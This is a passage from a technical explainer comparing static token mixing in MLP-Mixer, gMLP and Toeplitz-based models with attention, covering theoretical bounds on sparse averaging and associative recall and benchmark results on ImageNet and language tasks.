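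When weights belong to absolute positions, the model also has to learn the same relation separately at each position. To copy the previous token in a sequence of 128 positions, the matrix at the start of this section needs the right value in 127 separate entries just below the diagonal. Learning to copy from position 5 to position 6 doesn't help it copy from position 105 to position 106. Mai, Pannatier and colleagues (2022), in *HyperMixer*, regard this as a serious handicap for language, where the same relation between words can occur anywhere in a sentence. Attention, by contrast, uses the same W_QK for every pair of positions. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, suspect that MLP-Mixer fell behind a transformer on one of their synthetic tasks because it had to learn a local pattern separately at each position.

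Separate weights for each position let the model distinguish positions, so neither MLP-Mixer nor gMLP needs position encodings. But MLP-Mixer has no built-in information about which patches are neighbors. If every training image has its patches scrambled in the same order, reordering the columns of W1 and the rows of W2 undoes the scrambling. Tolstikhin and colleagues found that a Mixer trained on such images learned as well as one trained on normal images.

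The number of weights can also grow quickly. An N × N matrix has 16,384 entries for 128 positions, 262,144 for 512 and about 4.2 million for 2,048, and each layer has its own matrix. gMLP's computation also grows quadratically with N, as attention's does. According to the formulas from Liu, Dai and colleagues, multiplying by W in a block with 3,072 hidden channels takes 1,536 × N² multiplications and additions, exactly as many as the two position-by-position products in an attention layer with 768 channels.

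How fast MLP-Mixer's computation grows with the number of patches, N, depends on whether the hidden width, M, grows too. Tolstikhin and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which is correct if M stays fixed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in their survey of MLP-based vision models, *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?*, describe it as quadratic because they let M grow in proportion to N. The enlargement method above also increases M in proportion to N.

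Mai and colleagues remove the length limit by generating the mixing weights. In HyperMixer, a small MLP turns each token's vector into one row of W1^T, and either the same MLP or a second one produces the rows of W2. The same rule applies at every position, so a longer text produces more rows. Because the weights come from the tokens, the mixing is input-dependent, and HyperMixer's results are not evidence for what static mixing can do.

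### One weight per distance

A static layer can treat all positions alike if its weights depend only on the offset between positions. Its weight matrix then has a constant value along each diagonal and is called a Toeplitz matrix. With four positions, the matrix has 16 entries but only seven different values.

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | t_0 | t_−1 | t_−2 | t_−3 |
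| To 2 | t_1 | t_0 | t_−1 | t_−2 |
| To 3 | t_2 | t_1 | t_0 | t_−1 |
| To 4 | t_3 | t_2 | t_1 | t_0 |

For N positions, the distances run from −(N − 1) to N − 1, so the matrix needs 2N − 1 weights. With 128 positions, that is 255 weights instead of 16,384. The copying matrix is also a Toeplitz matrix, with t_0 = −1, t_1 = 1 and every other value zero, so the single weight t_1 replaces 127 separate entries.

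Liu, Dai and colleagues first trained gMLP to fill in masked words with an unrestricted W, and the learned matrices came out close to Toeplitz anyway. They argue that this happens because shifting a text by a few positions does not change which word belongs in a gap. They then imposed the Toeplitz form in their other experiments on text and saw no loss of quality, so nearly all of the separate weights were redundant, at least for this task.

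Toeplitz matrices also allow faster computation, because the fast Fourier transform can multiply one by a column in about N log N steps instead of N². Badger and Roland (2026) use such matrices in models that generate text in *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models*. They found that ordinary matrix multiplication was still slightly faster for sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, because it makes better use of the hardware, but the Fourier method was faster for longer ones.

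On images, Yu and colleagues constrain the matrix further by making it circulant, which means it is a Toeplitz matrix that wraps around, so the last patch counts as a neighbor of the first. A circulant matrix over N patches needs only N weights, so 196 patches need 196 weights instead of the 38,416 in a full square matrix. They use separate weights for each of eight groups of channels, which brings the total to 1,568 and gives better accuracy than the original shared matrices.

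A Toeplitz matrix still limits the length of the text. Its 255 weights cover distances of up to 127 positions, and a longer text contains pairs that are farther apart. *Toeplitz Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (Qin, Han and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a small network that takes a distance as input and returns the weights for that distance, one for each channel. The model also multiplies each weight by a decay factor that shrinks with distance. Trained on sequences of 512 tokens, it kept a consistent perplexity on sequences of up to about 14,000.

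The mixing is still static, so the weight on the previous token is the same whether that token is a comma or a name. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, notes that early state-space models have the same limitation and that later ones added input-dependent parameters to overcome it.

### A mixer as an unusual convolution

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Qin and colleagues show that a convolution along a sequence is multiplication by a Toeplitz matrix whose entries are zero beyond a certain distance from the diagonal. gMLP with Toeplitz weights is therefore a convolution whose kernel is long enough to reach every position.

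The connection with MLP-Mixer is less direct. Each of the 384 hidden units in Mixer-B/16's token-mixing MLP has 196 incoming weights, one for each patch, which form a 14 × 14 kernel covering the whole image. The kernel fits in only one place, so it never slides. Tolstikhin and colleagues can therefore call their model "a very special CNN" (convolutional neural network), even though it doesn't respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, which is the property that usually makes convolutions useful on images.

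The closest standard operation is the depthwise convolution, which processes each channel separately.

| Operation | Positions it combines | Same rule at every position? | Mixing weights across channels | Do the weights depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise convolution | A small neighborhood | Yes | Separate for each channel | No |
| Token-mixing MLP in MLP-Mixer | All | No | Shared by all | No |
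| Toeplitz mixing in gMLP | All | Yes | Shared by all | No |
| Attention | All | Yes | Shared within each head | Yes |

Training can restore some of the convolutional structure that the design leaves out. When Liu, Dai and colleagues trained gMLP on images with an unrestricted W, the weights they inspected were concentrated on nearby patches and had much the same shape at every position, so each matrix had in effect learned a convolution with an irregular kernel. In MLP-Mixer, some hidden units in the early layers cover the whole image and others only a small region, while the deeper layers show no clear structure. Liu, Li and colleagues observe that more of the early units become local as the training set grows, and conclude that convolutions could replace the early layers. They could not tell whether the deeper layers are disordered because there was too little training data or because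 those layers need to be.

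## What theory says about fixed and input-dependent mixing

A flattened network receives all N × D numbers at once, so the impossibility proof for position-wise MLPs does not apply to it. By the classical universal approximation theorem, such a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function of a fixed-length input on a closed and bounded set. An attention layer computes a continuous function of its table, so a large enough flattened MLP can approximate it at a fixed length. The remaining question is how many neurons, weights and training examples the MLP needs.

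### Universality in context

Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, extend the theorem to functions of a query and a context, which they describe as a list of N distinct tokens with their relative frequencies. Earlier work had proved that transformers can approximate every continuous function of this kind, and Kratsios and Furuya prove that ordinary MLPs can too. Their construction works like a lookup table. It divides the inputs into small cells, finds an input's cell by computing distances to reference contexts, and returns the value stored for that cell. The guarantee excludes a small region between the cells, where the error can be larger.

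The table requires a network whose width and depth both grow in proportion to N^(2C), where C is the length of the context counting repetitions. For ten different tokens, that factor is 10^20. This is the size of one construction, and a much smaller MLP might also work. The paper gives the same sizes for transformers because it builds them by converting the MLP, so the theorem cannot be used to compare the sizes the two architectures need. It also treats contexts as unordered, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input, and it does not cover training or data.

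Two architectures can both represent a function while one needs far more weights than the other. This is another possible source of the transformer's advantage, which Kratsios and Furuya conclude must come from statistics or optimization.

### Sparse averaging

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved a gap of this kind for a task called sparse averaging. Each position holds its own position number, a list of q positions and a data vector with d′ entries. It must output the mean of the data vectors at the positions on its list. If q = 2 and position 5 lists positions 1 and 3, which hold 0.2 and 0.6, then position 5 must output 0.4. The lists change from one input to the next, so no single set of averaging weights is right for all inputs.

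One attention head can solve the task with a width proportional to d′ + q log N:

1. Each position has a fixed key made of random signs. With about q log N entries, these keys are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. The MLP before the attention layer turns a position's list into a query. The query's dot product is 1 with the keys of the q named positions and at most 1/2 with any other key.
3. The head multiplies these scores by about 2 log(4N/ε), where ε is the permitted error. After the softmax, each named position has a weight close to 1/q, and all the others together have at most about ε/2.
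4. The values are the data vectors, so the weighted average is close to the required mean.

Doubling the sequence from 1,024 to 2,048 positions raises log N by only a tenth. The dependence on q is close to the best possible, because the query has to encode which positions are on the list. Sanford and colleagues prove this by turning the head into a communication protocol between two people who each hold q bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. Finding out takes at least q bits of communication, and the protocol's only message is the query vector.

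A fully connected network on the flattened input needs at least Nd′/2 first-layer neurons to keep its error within 1/(2q) if q is at most N/2, whatever its later layers are. With fewer neurons, some change to the data leaves every first-layer neuron unchanged. The proof therefore builds two data sets, z and −z, that produce identical first-layer values, scales them so that the data vector at one position has length 1, and puts that position on a list. The two correct answers then differ by 2/q, but the network gives the same output for both, so it must be wrong by at least 1/q on one of them.

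For a table the size of Mixer-B/16's, with 196 positions and 768 data channels, the bound is 75,264 neurons. A fully connected first layer of that width has at least 11.3 billion weights.

The head's width counts numbers per position, while the flattened network's width counts numbers for the whole sequence. Over all N positions, the transformer holds at least as many numbers as the bound requires of the flattened network. It needs fewer weights, though, because the head uses the same matrices at every position and their size hardly depends on N, whereas the flattened network's first layer grows with N². The widths also leave out the computation in the transformer's position-wise MLPs. The proof allows these MLPs unlimited computing power and uses them to look up a query for each list. With 1,024 positions and q = 3, there are about 178 million possible lists.

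Attention also has limits. Sanford and colleagues show that one attention head of width 3 can determine, for each number in a sequence, whether it and another number sum to a multiple of M. If the sum must involve three numbers, a single attention layer fails unless the product of its width, number of heads and bits per number grows almost in proportion to the sequence length N. Attention compares positions in pairs, but this task requires comparing three at once. They conjecture that deeper transformers have the same difficulty, but show that two layers are enough if two of the three numbers are always neighbors.

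### Learning to select tokens

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied training on a simpler version of sparse averaging, with one list per sequence. Each data vector has d entries drawn from a normal distribution, and the list is random.

Their lower bound for flattened networks concerns the average error, where the earlier one concerned the worst case. Any network with fewer than Nd first-layer neurons has an expected squared error of at least

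(N − q) / (Nq(N − 1))

This bound is small. In the paper's experiments, N is 200, q is 3 and d is 5, so the bound is 0.00165, while a network that always outputs zero has an error of d/q, or 1.67. The bound therefore allows a network one neuron short of 1,000 to be almost perfect.

The bound becomes much stronger for narrower networks, although the paper does not derive this. The formula gives the minimum variance of the answer along one direction that the first layer misses. If the first layer misses k perpendicular directions, the variances add, so the bound is k times as large. With 500 neurons, the error is at least 0.82, about half that of always answering zero.

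Wang and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with a width of about d + q log N learns the task by gradient descent. In the experiments this width is 175. When the weights start at zero, training in effect changes only two numbers. One sets how sharply the head matches position codes, and it grows until nearly all the attention is on the named positions. The other sets how strongly the head copies the data at those positions, and it settles at 1. The trained model also worked on sequences of 250 to 400 tokens when training had used fresh random position codes at every step. With one fixed set of codes, the error on longer sequences never reached zero.

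The proof makes the problem easier than it would be in practice by assuming that training minimizes the exact average loss over all possible inputs and by giving the head a query that already matches the right codes. The title's "cannot" refers to flattened networks that are too narrow. The paper does not prove that a sufficiently wide one fails to learn.

In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) count training examples instead of neurons. In their task, the output at each position is an unknown function of the q tokens on that position's list. They compare flattened networks, one-layer transformers and recurrent networks that read the sequence in both directions.

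| Examples needed | All positions share one list | Each position has its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened network | At least about Nd | At least about Nd |
| Recurrent network | Almost independent of N | At least a power of N |
| One-layer transformer with q heads | Almost independent of N | Almost independent of N |

The result for flattened networks holds at any width. With n training examples, N positions and d channels, the expected squared error is at least 1 − n/(Nd), on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. For 100 positions and 10 channels, the expected error after 500 examples is therefore at least 0.5. The theorem assumes that training penalizes large weights or picks the smallest weights that fit the data. In both cases, each first-layer neuron's weights are a combination of the training inputs. The network therefore responds to at most n of the Nd directions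 in which inputs can vary, and the unknown function may depend on the others.

### What the bounds imply for a Mixer

All three lower bounds for flattened networks concern the first layer. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues allow any later layers, including attention, so their bound also applies to a network that begins with a fully connected layer and continues with attention. The proofs rely on the first layer combining all positions with separate weights for each, and they don't use the absence of attention.

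MLP-Mixer instead starts by applying the same linear map to every patch. In Mixer-B/16, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colors has 768 numbers, and the map turns them into 768 channels. The first layer can therefore preserve all 150,528 numbers in the image, and the skip connections can carry them onward. That is twice the 75,264 that the bound for sparse averaging requires and exactly the Nd that the bound for token selection requires, so neither bound is an obstacle.

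The argument about training examples also fails. Because the patches share weights, each training image supplies 196 vectors with 768 entries, so four images can be enough to cover every direction in which a single patch can vary. Theorems about "fully connected networks" or "MLPs" are therefore not evidence against static mixing, though these points don't prove that a Mixer can learn sparse averaging efficiently.

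### A lookup with static mixing

A simple lookup task shows more clearly where static mixing has difficulty. The arguments in this subsection are derived from the layers' definitions and are not published theorems.

Suppose each position holds a key and a value, and one further position holds a query. The network must deliver the value whose key equals the query. If there is no causal mask, static mixing can do this in three steps:

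1. A token-mixing layer copies the query into a spare channel at every position.
2. A position-wise MLP compares each position's own key with the copied query. It keeps the value if they match and writes zero otherwise.
3. A second token-mixing layer adds up the results and delivers the sum to the query's position.

The comparison needs only five neurons if keys are whole numbers and values lie between 0 and 10. Let r be the key minus the query and v the value. Then

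ReLU(v − 10r) + ReLU(v + 10r) − ReLU(v) − 10 ReLU(r) − 10 ReLU(−r)

equals v when r is 0, and 0 for every other whole number r.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Value | 4 | 3 | 6 | |
| Result for query 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Result for query 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The mixing weights are the same in the last two lines, but the answer comes from a different position in each. The position-wise MLPs do the selecting, at the positions that send the information. Recurrent networks can learn the shared-list task of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues for a similar reason. In that task, the list is already available at every position, so the network can check at each position whether that position is on the list.

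Handling several queries at once takes more room because every position must receive every query and keep a separate result for each. With 1,024 queries of 10 bits each, copies of the queries alone take up 10,240 bits at every position. An attention head also compares every pair of positions, but it doesn't have to store the scores in the residual stream.

Extra layers can replace some of this room. A sorting network orders a list by comparing and swapping items at fixed pairs of positions in a fixed sequence of rounds. Static mixing can bring the two items in each pair together, and a position-wise MLP can decide whether to swap them. One attention layer can look up the answers for 1,024 queries, each asking for a different one of 1,024 keys, while a standard sorting network takes 66 rounds to bring every query next to its key and another 66 to send the answers back.

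The causal mask removes the first step of the lookup. If the query comes last, as it does when a language model has to recall something from earlier in the text, the earlier positions never receive it. They therefore cannot compute whether they match, and they send the same information for every query. Suppose there are 1,024 earlier tokens, and the query at the last position is for one of them. Each token is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so it carries 10 bits. With static mixing, the sums that reach the last position depend only on the earlier tokens. The network must be able to answer any of the 1,024 possible queries from these sums, so they must determine every token, which takes 10,240 bits even though the answer contains only 10.

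With attention, the query affects the weights before any information moves between positions. The head can put nearly all its weight on the right position, so only the 10 bits needed for the answer have to move. The other tokens still take up memory, but they stay at their own positions.

This requirement is manageable for short texts. A vector of 768 channels with 16 bits each can hold 12,288 bits, and the information can arrive over several layers, so the last position can discard what it doesn't need after each layer. Real text is also more predictable than random tokens. But the amount of information grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the network must pack all of it into the sums in a form that later layers can decode.

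### Published bounds on recall

The published theorems on recall mostly concern gated convolutions, which multiply a convolution along the sequence by a gate. gMLP with Toeplitz weights has the same basic form. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) defines the multi-query associative recall task. At every position, if the current token has occurred before, the model must output the token that followed it. For example, in the sequence K 5 M 8 K, the correct output at the second K is 5. The task has many queries at varying distances from their keys, whereas earlier recall tests had one query at a fixed place.

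The difficulty for a convolution is that it has one weight per distance, while the distance to the matching key changes from input to input. Arora and colleagues give three constructions, for a vocabulary of c tokens:

| Mixing | Parameters, up to constants and logarithmic factors | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | c² | Constant |
| Gated convolution, fixed weights | N log c | Grows as a power of log N |
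| Gated convolution, weights computed from the input | tNc, for t different distances | Constant |

Attention's parameter count does not depend on N, but it is not always smaller. With N = 512 positions and c = 8,192 tokens, c² is about 67 million and N log c is under 7,000. The number of layers differs more clearly. The counting argument from the lookup example adds a condition for causal models: if a static network's width and number of layers both grow only as powers of log N, the numbers inside it must become more precise as the text gets longer. Training may not find these constructions. The two-layer gated convolutions that Arora and colleagues trained needed a width that grew with the sequence length.

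Within three months, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that a gated convolution with fixed weights needs at least log(2d) layers for this task, where d is the number of bits in a token's code. One way to understand the bound is to count the factors in each product. Each layer multiplies two quantities, so it can at most double the number of factors, while checking whether two d-bit codes are equal requires products of 2d factors. For 8,192 tokens, d is 13, and products of 26 factors take five layers.

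Five layers is a modest requirement, since even the smallest GPT-2 model has 12. The bound also covers only networks built from gates and convolutions, which compute polynomials. ReLU and GELU are not polynomials, so the bound does not directly apply to gMLP or to a stack with position-wise MLPs between the mixing layers.

Computing the mixing weights from the input is not always enough for recall. Arora and colleagues also prove that any model that reads a text from left to right needs memory of order N bits to solve the task. Attention meets this requirement because its stored keys and values grow with the text. Sanford and colleagues give a similar bound for sparse averaging, which needs at least (N − 1)/2 bits of memory even when each list names one position and each data vector is a single number. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) proves memory bounds for all recurrent networks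 whose memory grows more slowly than the sequence, and shows that adding one transformer layer removes the limitation.

Mamba falls under these bounds if its state has a fixed size, even though it computes its weights from the input. It selects what to keep from each token before the query arrives, whereas attention compares the query with every stored key. The gap remains in practice, and *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes recall as the ability in which fixed-state models most visibly trail attention.

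### Attention as an MLP with generated weights

*HyperMLP* treats an attention head as a two-layer MLP with one hidden unit per position. This may seem to contradict the asymmetry between attention and MLPs, but this MLP gains a hidden unit with every new token.

The earlier worked example shows why there is no contradiction. The change at position 1 left the vector at position 3 as (1, 1) but altered the first weight matrix, W_QK X^T. Its first column went from (1, 0) to (2, 0), while the other two stayed at (0, 1) and (1, 1), all multiplied by ln 2. The MLP at position 3 therefore had the same input but different weights, so it could give different outputs. The impossibility proof covers MLPs whose weights are the same for every input after training. Here, building the weights requires collecting the vectors from all the allowed positions, which is the cross-position mixing that a position-wise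 MLP lacks.

The MLP view treats the softmax in attention as an activation function, which suggests trying others, such as a normalized ReLU that sets negative scores to zero. In small models with otherwise matching features, the average score on a set of diagnostic tasks was 80.5 with ReLU and 80.2 with softmax, and the losses on ordinary text were nearly equal. For these models, the exact form of the softmax mattered little as long as the scores came from comparing tokens.

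*HyperMLP* also adds trainable mixing among the hidden units, each of which is tied to one position in ordinary attention. In one comparison of equal-sized models, this raised the average diagnostic score from 66.8 to 81.0. The score depended heavily on the order of the units. A larger version scored 81.8 when positions were numbered backward from the current token, but about 46 when they were numbered from the start of the text. A 1.3-billion-parameter variant with a gated activation, trained on 100 billion tokens, had the best average rank among eight models on 16 benchmarks (1.88, compared with 4.22 for softmax attention). All these models still compare the current token with every earlier one, so their results support adding learned mixing to attention rather than replacing attention with it.

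## Models trained without attention on images and masked text

A model that classifies images or fills in missing words sees its whole input at once, so the causal mask doesn't limit it. Static mixing can then, in principle, look things up by content, but we can't tell from theory whether trained networks do this well enough to match transformers. Two groups at Google studied this in 2021, one with MLP-Mixer on images and the other with gMLP on images and text.

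### Image classification in 2021

Both groups used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the model's first guess is right. Tolstikhin and colleagues compared MLP-Mixer with the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts images into patches the same way but mixes them with attention. Some models trained only on ImageNet, while others trained first on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images, or on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset with 300 million.

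| First training set | Model size | Mixer | ViT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Base | 76.44 | 79.67 | 3.23 |
| ImageNet | Large | 71.76 | 76.11 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-21k | Base | 80.64 | 84.59 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet-21k | Large | 82.89 | 84.46 | 1.57 |
| JFT-300M | Large | 84.82 | 85.63 | 0.81 |
| JFT-300M | Huge | 86.32 | 86.65 | 0.33 |

With higher-resolution images, the huge Mixer reached 87.94 percent and the huge ViT 88.55 percent. The Mixer also needed less compute. Its pretraining took about 1,000 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 2,300 for the ViT, and it classified 40 images per second on each core, compared with the ViT's 15.

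Moving from ImageNet to the larger ImageNet-21k cut the difference between the large models by more than half, but increased the difference between the base models from 3.23 to 3.95 points. The near-tie at the top therefore applies to large models trained on a great deal of data.

gMLP came close to a vision transformer without any extra data. Liu, Dai and colleagues compared it with DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but a better training method.

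| Model | Accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16, retrained by the gMLP team | 77.3 | 59 | 12.7 |
| gMLP-S | 79.6 | 20 | 4.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 22 | 4.6 |
| gMLP-B | 81.6 | 73 | 15.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 86 | 17.5 |

Repeated training runs differ by about 0.1 points, so a difference of 0.2 is very small. gMLP-B also uses fewer parameters and slightly less computation than DeiT-B. The best convolutional networks of the time did better than both models. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.3 percent, although it used larger images and more than twice as much computation.

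### Data and regularization

Tolstikhin and colleagues attribute MLP-Mixer's weak results when trained only on ImageNet to overfitting. The base-sized Mixer and ViT reached very similar losses on the training images, but the Mixer did worse on new ones. Making the Mixer larger lowered its accuracy from 76.44 to 71.76 percent, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the weak results.

"MLP-Mixer: An all-MLP Architecture for Vision" tested how the amount of training data affects Mixers by training them on 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of JFT-300M, always for the same number of steps. On the smallest subset, every Mixer overfitted strongly. As the data grew, the large Mixers improved faster than a convolutional network, and the performance gap between the large Mixer and the large ViT shrank.

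The other remedy for overfitting is regularization, which makes training images harder to memorize, for example by distorting them, blending pairs of them, or skipping random layers during training. These methods can matter more than the choice between attention and static mixing. In the comparison by Liu, Dai and colleagues, the original ViT-B/16 scores 77.9 percent and DeiT-B scores 81.8 percent, even though DeiT-B receives smaller images. Comparing architectures is therefore informative only if they are trained with the same method.

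Better regularization helped MLP-Mixer much less. The gMLP team's version of the recipe raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.4 to 77.3 percent, and Yu and colleagues got 77.2 percent with DeiT's settings. gMLP-S has about a third as many parameters as the retrained Mixer and scores 2.3 points higher. Both networks use static mixing, so most of the Mixer's deficit on ImageNet must come from something other than its lack of attention.

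Part of the explanation may be how much a network has to learn about spatial structure. MLP-Mixer has to learn from its training data that nearby patches are usually related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere, while convolutional networks have both facts built in. When Tolstikhin and colleagues shuffled the pixels across each whole image, using the same shuffle for every image, accuracy fell by about 75 percent for a convolutional network and about 45 percent for a Mixer. The Mixer's accuracy fell less because it has fewer built-in assumptions about how pixels are arranged.

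On images, gMLP's learned mixing weights came to resemble convolutions. These relations between patches depend on position and hardly at all on content, so constant weights can represent them. Building these relations into a model can also reduce the data it needs. Yu and colleagues used circulant matrices, which apply the same rule at every position. This raised Mixer-B/16's accuracy from 77.2 to 79.8 percent and reduced its parameters from 59 to 57 million. The largest ResMLP's accuracy rose from 79.8 to 80.6 percent. Yu and colleagues also gave groups of channels their own mixing weights, so the shared rule may not account for the whole gain.

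### Image models since 2021

Vision transformers have improved since then, largely without changing how they mix positions. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2 percent on ImageNet for a base-sized model with 87 million parameters, compared with 83.8 for DeiT-III, the previous best plain vision transformer. That is 2.6 points above gMLP-B's score from 2021, but the gap doesn't measure the value of attention, because the training methods differ. DeiT-III scores 2 points higher than the original DeiT-B with almost the same architecture. A fair test would train gMLP with the newer methods.

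Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023), in *Which Transformer to Favor*, avoided this problem by training more than 45 image models, including MLP-Mixer, with one procedure. The plain ViT was Pareto optimal on three of their four measures of efficiency, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and more efficient. On those three measures, MLP-Mixer therefore did not beat every ViT on both accuracy and efficiency, despite the speed advantage it had shown in 2021.

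Recent papers describe the 2021 results differently. *SpaRTAN* (2025) says MLP-style image models perform poorly compared with convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition* (2026) cites MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, which mixes patches by simple pooling, as evidence that image recognition may not need attention. Both descriptions fit the results, because models can reach good accuracy with static mixing, though MLP-Mixer is not an especially accurate example.

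Researchers also still design image models without attention. *Vision KAN* (2026) reports 80.3 percent accuracy with 3.2 billion operations per image, compared with 79.8 percent and 4.6 billion for DeiT-S. MLP-Mixer is still used in specialized work. *Transformer-based machine learning using low-level calorimeter signals for collimated photon identification* (2026) includes a one-layer Mixer as a lightweight alternative to attention in particle physics, and *Classification of COVID-19 cases from chest CT volumes* (2026) combines a three-dimensional Mixer with a convolutional network. Large systems that combine images and language have mostly kept attention. According to Wang, Ren and colleagues, SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL still process images with essentially the original ViT design.

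### Predicting masked words

Text is a harder test for static mixing because the relevant words can be anywhere in a passage. Liu, Dai and colleagues used the pretraining method of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018. The method is to hide some of the tokens in a text and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides.

They measured perplexity on the masked tokens. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. In their controlled comparison, they trained every model for 125,000 steps on the same collection of news text, with inputs of up to 128 tokens. In the table, f(Z) is the hidden table Z multiplied by gMLP's constant mixing matrix, plus a bias.

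| Model | Perplexity | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with absolute positions | 4.37 | 110 |
| Transformer with relative positions | 4.26 | 110 |
| The same, without content-dependent attention | 5.64 | 96 |
| MLP-Mixer | 5.34 | 112 |
| gMLP, linear: f(Z) | 5.14 | 92 |
| gMLP, additive: Z + f(Z) | 4.97 | 92 |
| gMLP, multiplicative: Z ⊙ f(Z) | 4.53 | 92 |
| gMLP, multiplicative and split: Z1 ⊙ f(Z2) | 4.35 | 102 |

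In the third model, attention weights depend only on the distance between two positions, not on the tokens. Each head in each layer learns its own weight for each distance. This model had constant attention patterns from the start of training, whereas other researchers later put such patterns into encoders that were already trained.

Removing the content-dependent part of attention raises perplexity by 1.38. The final version of gMLP also uses the same mixing weights for every text, but it closes about 93 percent of that gap. The remaining 0.09 is larger than the variation between runs, about 0.01, but much smaller than the effect of doubling a model's size.

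Most of the recovery in gMLP comes from its gate, which lets the influence of one token on another vary with the text. All four versions of gMLP have 36 blocks and mix positions with a constant matrix. The first three also have the same number of parameters and differ only in how they combine the mixed values with the position's own. Replacing addition with multiplication, which creates the gate, lowers perplexity from 4.97 to 4.53, and no other change contributes to this drop. Splitting the channels lowers perplexity by a further 0.18 but also adds 10 million parameters.

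The comparison also shows that the result for the transformer without content-dependent attention is a poor guide to static mixing in general. That transformer's mixing weights come from a softmax, so they are all positive and add up to 1, and it has no gate. It can do badly for those reasons as well as because its weights don't depend on the input.

gMLP may also have succeeded because it is deeper and narrower than the transformer, with 36 blocks instead of 12 layers. Liu, Dai and colleagues checked whether transformers also benefit from this shape. In a similar setup, a 24-layer transformer as narrow as gMLP had a worse perplexity than the usual 12-layer one, 5.08 compared with 4.83. The deeper transformer had fewer parameters, 92 million instead of 110 million, but other deep and narrow transformers did no better.

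### Single sentences and sentence pairs

Once a model has learned to predict hidden words, users normally fine-tune it by training it further on labeled examples of a particular task. Liu, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned gMLP and the transformer, each at four sizes, on two tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

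| Parameters (millions), transformer / gMLP | Perplexity | SST-2 accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 / 59 | 4.91 / 5.25 | 90.4 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 77.7 |
| 110 / 102 | 4.26 / 4.35 | 91.3 / 92.3 | 83.3 / 80.9 |
| 195 / 187 | 3.83 / 3.79 | 92.1 / 93.5 | 85.2 / 82.8 |
| 365 / 357 | 3.47 / 3.43 | 92.8 / 95.1 | 86.3 / 84.6 |

gMLP wins on single sentences at every size and loses on sentence pairs at every size. At the two larger sizes it has the better perplexity and still loses on MNLI, so perplexity does not capture whatever it lacks. Its disadvantage shrinks from 3.8 to 1.7 points as the models grow, but the cost in size is considerable. The gMLP with 357 million parameters is less accurate on MNLI than the transformer with 195 million.

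Liu, Dai and colleagues suspected that attention helps the model align the two sentences. For example, if the premise is "The museum closes at five" and the hypothesis is "Visitors can enter the museum at six", the model has to compare "five" with "six". The distance between the words to be compared changes from one example to the next. Changing distances also make associative recall hard for static layers.

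Static mixing might handle sentence pairs using the lookup construction from the theory section, in which position-wise MLPs check for matches. Almost every word of one sentence can act as a query, so this method needs many channels or many layers. This fits the finding that gMLP's disadvantage shrinks with model size, although nobody has shown that gMLP learned such a method.

SQuAD tests the same ability on longer texts. The model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. For these tests, Liu, Dai and colleagues pretrained new models for a million steps on a broader collection of web text, with up to 512 tokens at a time.

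| Model | Parameters (millions) | Compute (billion operations) | Perplexity | SST-2 | MNLI | SQuAD v1.1 | SQuAD v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 110 | 101 | 4.17 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| gMLP, base | 130 | 158 | 4.28 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 70.1 |
| aMLP, base | 109 | 129 | 3.95 | 93.4 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 |
| Transformer, large | 336 | 341 | 3.35 | 94.3 | 87.0 | 92.0 | 81.0 |
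| gMLP, large | 365 | 430 | 3.32 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| aMLP, large | 316 | 370 | 3.19 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 85.4 |
| gMLP, extra large | 941 | 1,091 | 2.89 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 90.9 | 82.1 |

At base size, gMLP scores 8.5 points lower than the transformer on SQuAD v2.0 but only 1.9 points lower on MNLI, even though it has 18 percent more parameters and uses 57 percent more computation.

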